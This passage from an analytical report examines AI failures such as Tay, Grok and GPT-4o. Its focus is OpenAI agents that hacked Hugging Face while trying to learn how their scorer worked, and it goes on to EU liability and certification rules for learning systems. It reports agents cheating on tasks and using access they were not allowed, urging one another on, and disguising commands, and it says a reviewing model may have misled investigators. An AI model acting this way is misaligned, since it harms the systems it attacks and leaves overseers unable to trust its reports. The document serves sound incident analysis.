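OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to find the solutions online. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They already knew how to produce the secret text that counted as an answer, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR's explanation is more convincing because it explains why the agents kept going once they had the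 answers, and OpenAI's shorter account is largely consistent with it.

The behaviour thus had several causes. Training had given the agents a tendency to cheat, and their tools and permissions let them reach things they shouldn't have. The agents also influenced one another through a message board that served as shared memory. For instance, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another posted an instruction to go ahead. Others read the same board and refused to take part.

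OpenAI also repeated the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its products, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the instructions and software affect the behaviour, but OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

METR's investigation is an outside check on what the agents did, but not on where the behaviour came from. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour, and the investigators could not run the main model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the investigation to events from 7 to 13 July. Commenters on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to these limits and to OpenAI's right to remove material before publication.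 METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The records were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised commands it was running, though METR found only small trials of this technique. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and cannot rule out that it misled the investigators.

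### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Layer | Original, acquired or new environment | Who noticed, and when | Checks beforehand | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Self-adjusting controller | Original rule; gain acquired in flight; new conditions | The pilot, during the flight | 64 earlier flights | Flight data, film, later simulation |
| Tay | Repeat function, possibly memory or weights | Partly original; lasting learning unproven | The public, within hours | Stress tests | Microsoft's statement |
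| GPT-4o | Weights | Original tendency that training strengthened | Users, within three days | Standard tests, A/B tests | Return to the old version, review of training |
| Grok | Code and instructions | Original ability; new instructions | xAI, the next morning | None described | Ablations |
| Claude | Code and servers | New faults, one of which exposed an old one | Users, over several weeks | Benchmarks, small trial releases | Change records, reversals, reproduced errors |
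| OpenAI's agents | Weights, shared notes, permissions, instructions | Acquired in training and through notes; impossible tasks | Some staff in May; Hugging Face before OpenAI made the link | Tests of the isolated environment | Transcripts, repeated tests |

In two pairs of cases, similar symptoms came from different layers. Tay and Grok both posted hateful messages on the same social network, but Tay's users supplied some of its words, while an xAI update changed Grok's instructions. Users of both GPT-4o and Claude noticed that their assistant had changed, but only OpenAI had changed the weights. The X-15 and the OpenAI agents have no close counterpart among the six cases, so they don't help test this pattern.

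In most of the cases, investigators found the cause through records, reruns or both, though not equally well. The X-15 and Claude investigations had both. xAI relied mainly on reruns but published no measurements. By returning to the old GPT-4o, OpenAI identified the update as the cause, but not which part of it was at fault. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had enormous records and repeated the tests with different instructions, but it has not published a rerun of the training without the rewards it blames. For Tay, Microsoft published neither records nor reruns, so nobody outside the company can say how much the chatbot learned.

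Six cases can't show how common such failures are or which layer causes most of them. These cases are known because the failures were conspicuous and someone published an explanation. Engineers can remove a bad line of instructions and test the result within hours, whereas tracing a tendency to its training data may take months or fail. Published cases may therefore overrepresent faults in code and instructions relative to faults in weights. Failures that staff catch before release, and those that nobody notices, are also mostly missing from the published record.

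Companies also decide which causes to investigate. xAI investigated the instructions it had given its model and declared the model itself uninvolved, and Microsoft described the attack on Tay but not the design choice that made it possible. Either company may have known more than it published, or may have stopped investigating once it could explain enough to fix the immediate problem.

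## How certification and liability rules treat a system that learns

Even after a company knows enough to fix a problem, a court may still have to decide who pays for the harm, and a regulator whether the system can stay on the market. Both decisions have traditionally depended on whether the behaviour was original or acquired. A safety certificate covers the tested version, and a manufacturer is liable for faults present when the product left the factory. A system that learns in use can diverge from the tested version and cause harm through a fault it developed later.

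### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do after it has learned from experience, so it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible if the machine hurts someone. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm they do.

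In 2009, the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that the problem had been a barrier to introducing surgical robots that learn from past operations, because the surgeon usually answers for mistakes during an operation. It also expected such systems to be hard to insure without clear responsibility and a formal process for certifying them. But it warned against keeping them out of use if they fail less often than systems with human operators.

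The first step in Matthias's argument is the weakest, because a manufacturer who can't predict which habits a machine will pick up can still predict that it will pick up some, and chooses to sell it anyway. The law also often makes people pay for harm they couldn't foresee. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes strict liability, under which someone who uses a dangerous object for their own purposes also bears the loss if it does harm. The victim doesn't have to prove misconduct. This rule places responsibility on the person who benefits from the object. Liability can also be based on control, so that whoever was able to change the machine pays.

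Under either rule, a victim can get compensation before anyone has traced the cause. Neither rule establishes that anyone is morally to blame, so part of Matthias's gap remains. The rules may also only postpone the tracing. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect an operator who has paid under strict liability to try to recover the money from the companies that supplied the system, and someone may then have to prove a defect.

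### A harmful habit under EU liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive relies mainly on control. It applies to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, which the online law collection Lexaris reproduces, was "after 9 December", and the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap.

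A hypothetical robot mower learns from its owner. At first it stops whenever it detects something in its way, which happens often in long grass, and the owner keeps pressing "continue". Over the summer it learns to stop less often, and one day it runs over a visitor's foot, though it would have stopped when it was first delivered.

The visitor must first show that the mower is defective. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. According to one of the recitals, a company that builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm that results. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties.

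Legal scholars disagree about how courts should judge such a product. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, describes two proposed tests. Under the first, a product fails if its manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative. The mower fails this test because its maker could have let it learn routes without letting it learn when to stop. Under the second, a product passes if its ability to learn substantially reduces risk compared with a person doing the same job. The mower might pass this test if people with ordinary mowers have far more accidents, even though this habit was easy to prevent.

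The maker's natural defence is that the mower learned the habit after sale, because manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. But the directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades" is enough for control. A maker that can update the mower therefore can't avoid liability by proving that the habit was learned rather than original. If the maker can't update it, the visitor could still argue that the real defect was the learning procedure, which was there from the start.

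The maker owes the same compensation even if the owner trained the mower badly, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. If the mower had injured the owner instead, a court could reduce the compensation if the owner was negligent, for example by not installing a safety update. A company that substantially modifies the mower outside the maker's control and then sells it becomes liable as a manufacturer.

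The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was in the manufacturer's control, whatever the company itself knew. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, experts had suggested that this defence shouldn't apply to systems that keep learning. The directive keeps the defence, though member states may restrict it. In published experiments, ordinary feedback has taught language-model agents harmful shortcuts, which will make the defence harder to use, at least for such agents.

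### Proving the defect

A victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be very hard with a learned system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues imagine a street-cleaning robot that hits a pushchair parked in front of an advertisement with similar colours. The robot's vision program may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the advertisement, perhaps after an update that made it ignore uncertain detections. Vandals could also have used stickers to confuse it, or an attacker could have taken over one of the robot's control units. An expert with access to the logs might establish that the robot hadn't detected the pushchair, but not why. The manufacturer could reply that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

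The directive makes such cases easier to win. Once victims have shown that their claim is plausible, they can demand the relevant evidence, and the court has to presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't hand it over. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then has to presume them. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. According to the recitals, the victim doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The mower's victim would therefore probably not need to find out when the mower learned its habit.

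An important weakness of these rules is that a manufacturer can disclose only the evidence it has, and one that never recorded what its mowers learned has little. The recitals do provide for a presumption of defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. Where no law requires logging, a company may prefer having no records to having incriminating ones, although it would then have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

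The date of a learned change can still matter because liability normally ends ten years after a product enters the market. The period restarts after a substantial modification, which under the recitals can include "the continuous learning of an AI system". Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also increase the risk or create a different hazard. If the mower entered the market in 2027 and learned not to stop in 2031, and this counted as a substantial modification, liability could last until 2041 instead of 2037. A victim who relied on the later date would need evidence of when the behaviour changed, such as a comparison of saved versions of the system.

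Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed time limit on liability suits changing products poorly, but may be long enough because products become obsolete so quickly. The European Law Institute had proposed lifting the limit for damage from machine learning unless the manufacturer could prove that the defect was there from the start. This would have given manufacturers a reason to argue that their products' defects were original rather than learned. Legislators didn't adopt the proposal.

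Izquierdo Grau argues, less convincingly, that the rule on continued learning should cover only generative AI, which he assumes keeps learning after sale. But most large generative models have fixed weights, and a simple pricing program can learn continuously. The directive's wording covers any product that can learn, and courts have good reason to follow it.

The directive covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property that people use only for professional purposes or any data that they use professionally. A shop whose agent learned to grant unreasonable refunds couldn't recover the money under it. The shop would need another legal basis, such as its contract with the supplier, and may know too little about the agent to make its case.

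### Certificates for systems that change

Regulators certify a particular version of a system, but two copies of that version can behave differently after a year of learning in different places. The simplest solution is to forbid learning after approval. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that experts on vehicle safety rules reached a preliminary consensus on such a ban in 2021. The European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that stop learning before approval.

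EU law is more permissive in general. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Developers have to show that a high-risk system, such as one that assesses job applicants or serves as a safety component, meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the developer didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

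For systems that continue to learn, the rules exempt changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The mower's maker could have planned for it to choose its own routes within a marked lawn, for example, but could hardly have planned for it to do "whatever stops the owner pressing the button", because nobody can test in advance everything that this might lead to. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, commenting on the 2021 draft, which took the same approach, warned that foreseeing the changes may be virtually impossible in some contexts.

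The Act also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A similar problem arises when a hospital model retrains on data from patients whom its own alerts helped to save.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery now has its own rules, and the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to them by 2 August 2028.

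A grace period also lets a developer that sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes "any significant change to the design". The recital on this doesn't cover learning, so it is unclear whether a learned change counts as a change to the design. If it doesn't, an adaptive system could alter its behaviour for years without ever having been assessed. If it does, one customer's copy might lose its exemption while unsold units of the same model keep theirs.

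The US Food and Drug Administration handles planned changes to medical devices in a similar way, through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit authority to approve these in 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company could plan to retrain an X-ray-reading program on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it still detects a stated share of fractures. Once the agency authorises the plan, the company can make these changes without applying again. Like the AI Act's exception, this works for improvements that someone can describe beforehand, but helps little with behaviour that nobody expected.

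### When safety tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that safety test results become outdated when a system's weights change in use, because users soon have a different model from the one a government institute tested and reported on. In the initiative's example, users of an imaginary assistant called CodeBot object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals with a legitimate reason to ask. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it, and the original report on its refusals is no longer accurate.

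The reasoning is sound, but the initiative doesn't estimate how quickly a test result goes out of date. It also acknowledges that the leading models don't yet learn this way at scale. It treats memory as a lesser problem because people can delete a harmful document. Yet in experiments by Shao and colleagues, a coding model with frozen weights refused far fewer malicious requests once it had its own notes. Test results for an agent can therefore go out of date even if its weights never change.

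The AI Act has rules for systems that learn after sale, and the liability directive can make a manufacturer pay because it kept control of the system, regardless of who made which decision. The initiative therefore underestimates EU law when it also claims that current rules assume a clear line between development and use, and that liability law assumes someone can point to a human decision.

The initiative suggests four responses, which it says are not fully developed. Existing rules require parts of them:

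| Proposal | Closest existing rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drift limits, with new tests if a system moves too far from its tested state | AI Act: new assessment after an unplanned substantial modification | A measure of drift and an automatic trigger |
| Logs of what a system learned in use | AI Act: high-risk systems must record events automatically | A record of what each event taught the system |
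| Separation of stable safety parts from parts that learn | No general duty in the AI Act | Most of the proposal |
| Continuous certification, with regulators watching in real time | AI Act: developers must monitor high-risk systems after sale | Real-time access for regulators |

The size of a change in a system's weights is a poor measure for drift limits. In the MIT experiment, a tiny edit to a small model's weights greatly changed its mathematics score. A limit on behaviour, such as a maximum fall in refusals on a fixed set of requests, would be more useful, but it would cover only the behaviour those requests test.

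Separating safety functions from the parts that learn is easier outside the model than inside it. The mower's maker could put the emergency stop in a small program that learning can't alter, much as run-time assurance does for aircraft. According to the initiative, the same weights inside a neural network support both useful skills and refusals, so there is no obvious part to lock against further learning.

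Continuous certification could also affect what the system learns. The initiative warns that a system that learns from everything it encounters will also learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Inspectors could avoid this by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards. They would need the current weights and memory from the developer, and if each customer's copy learns separately, they would have to choose which copies to test.
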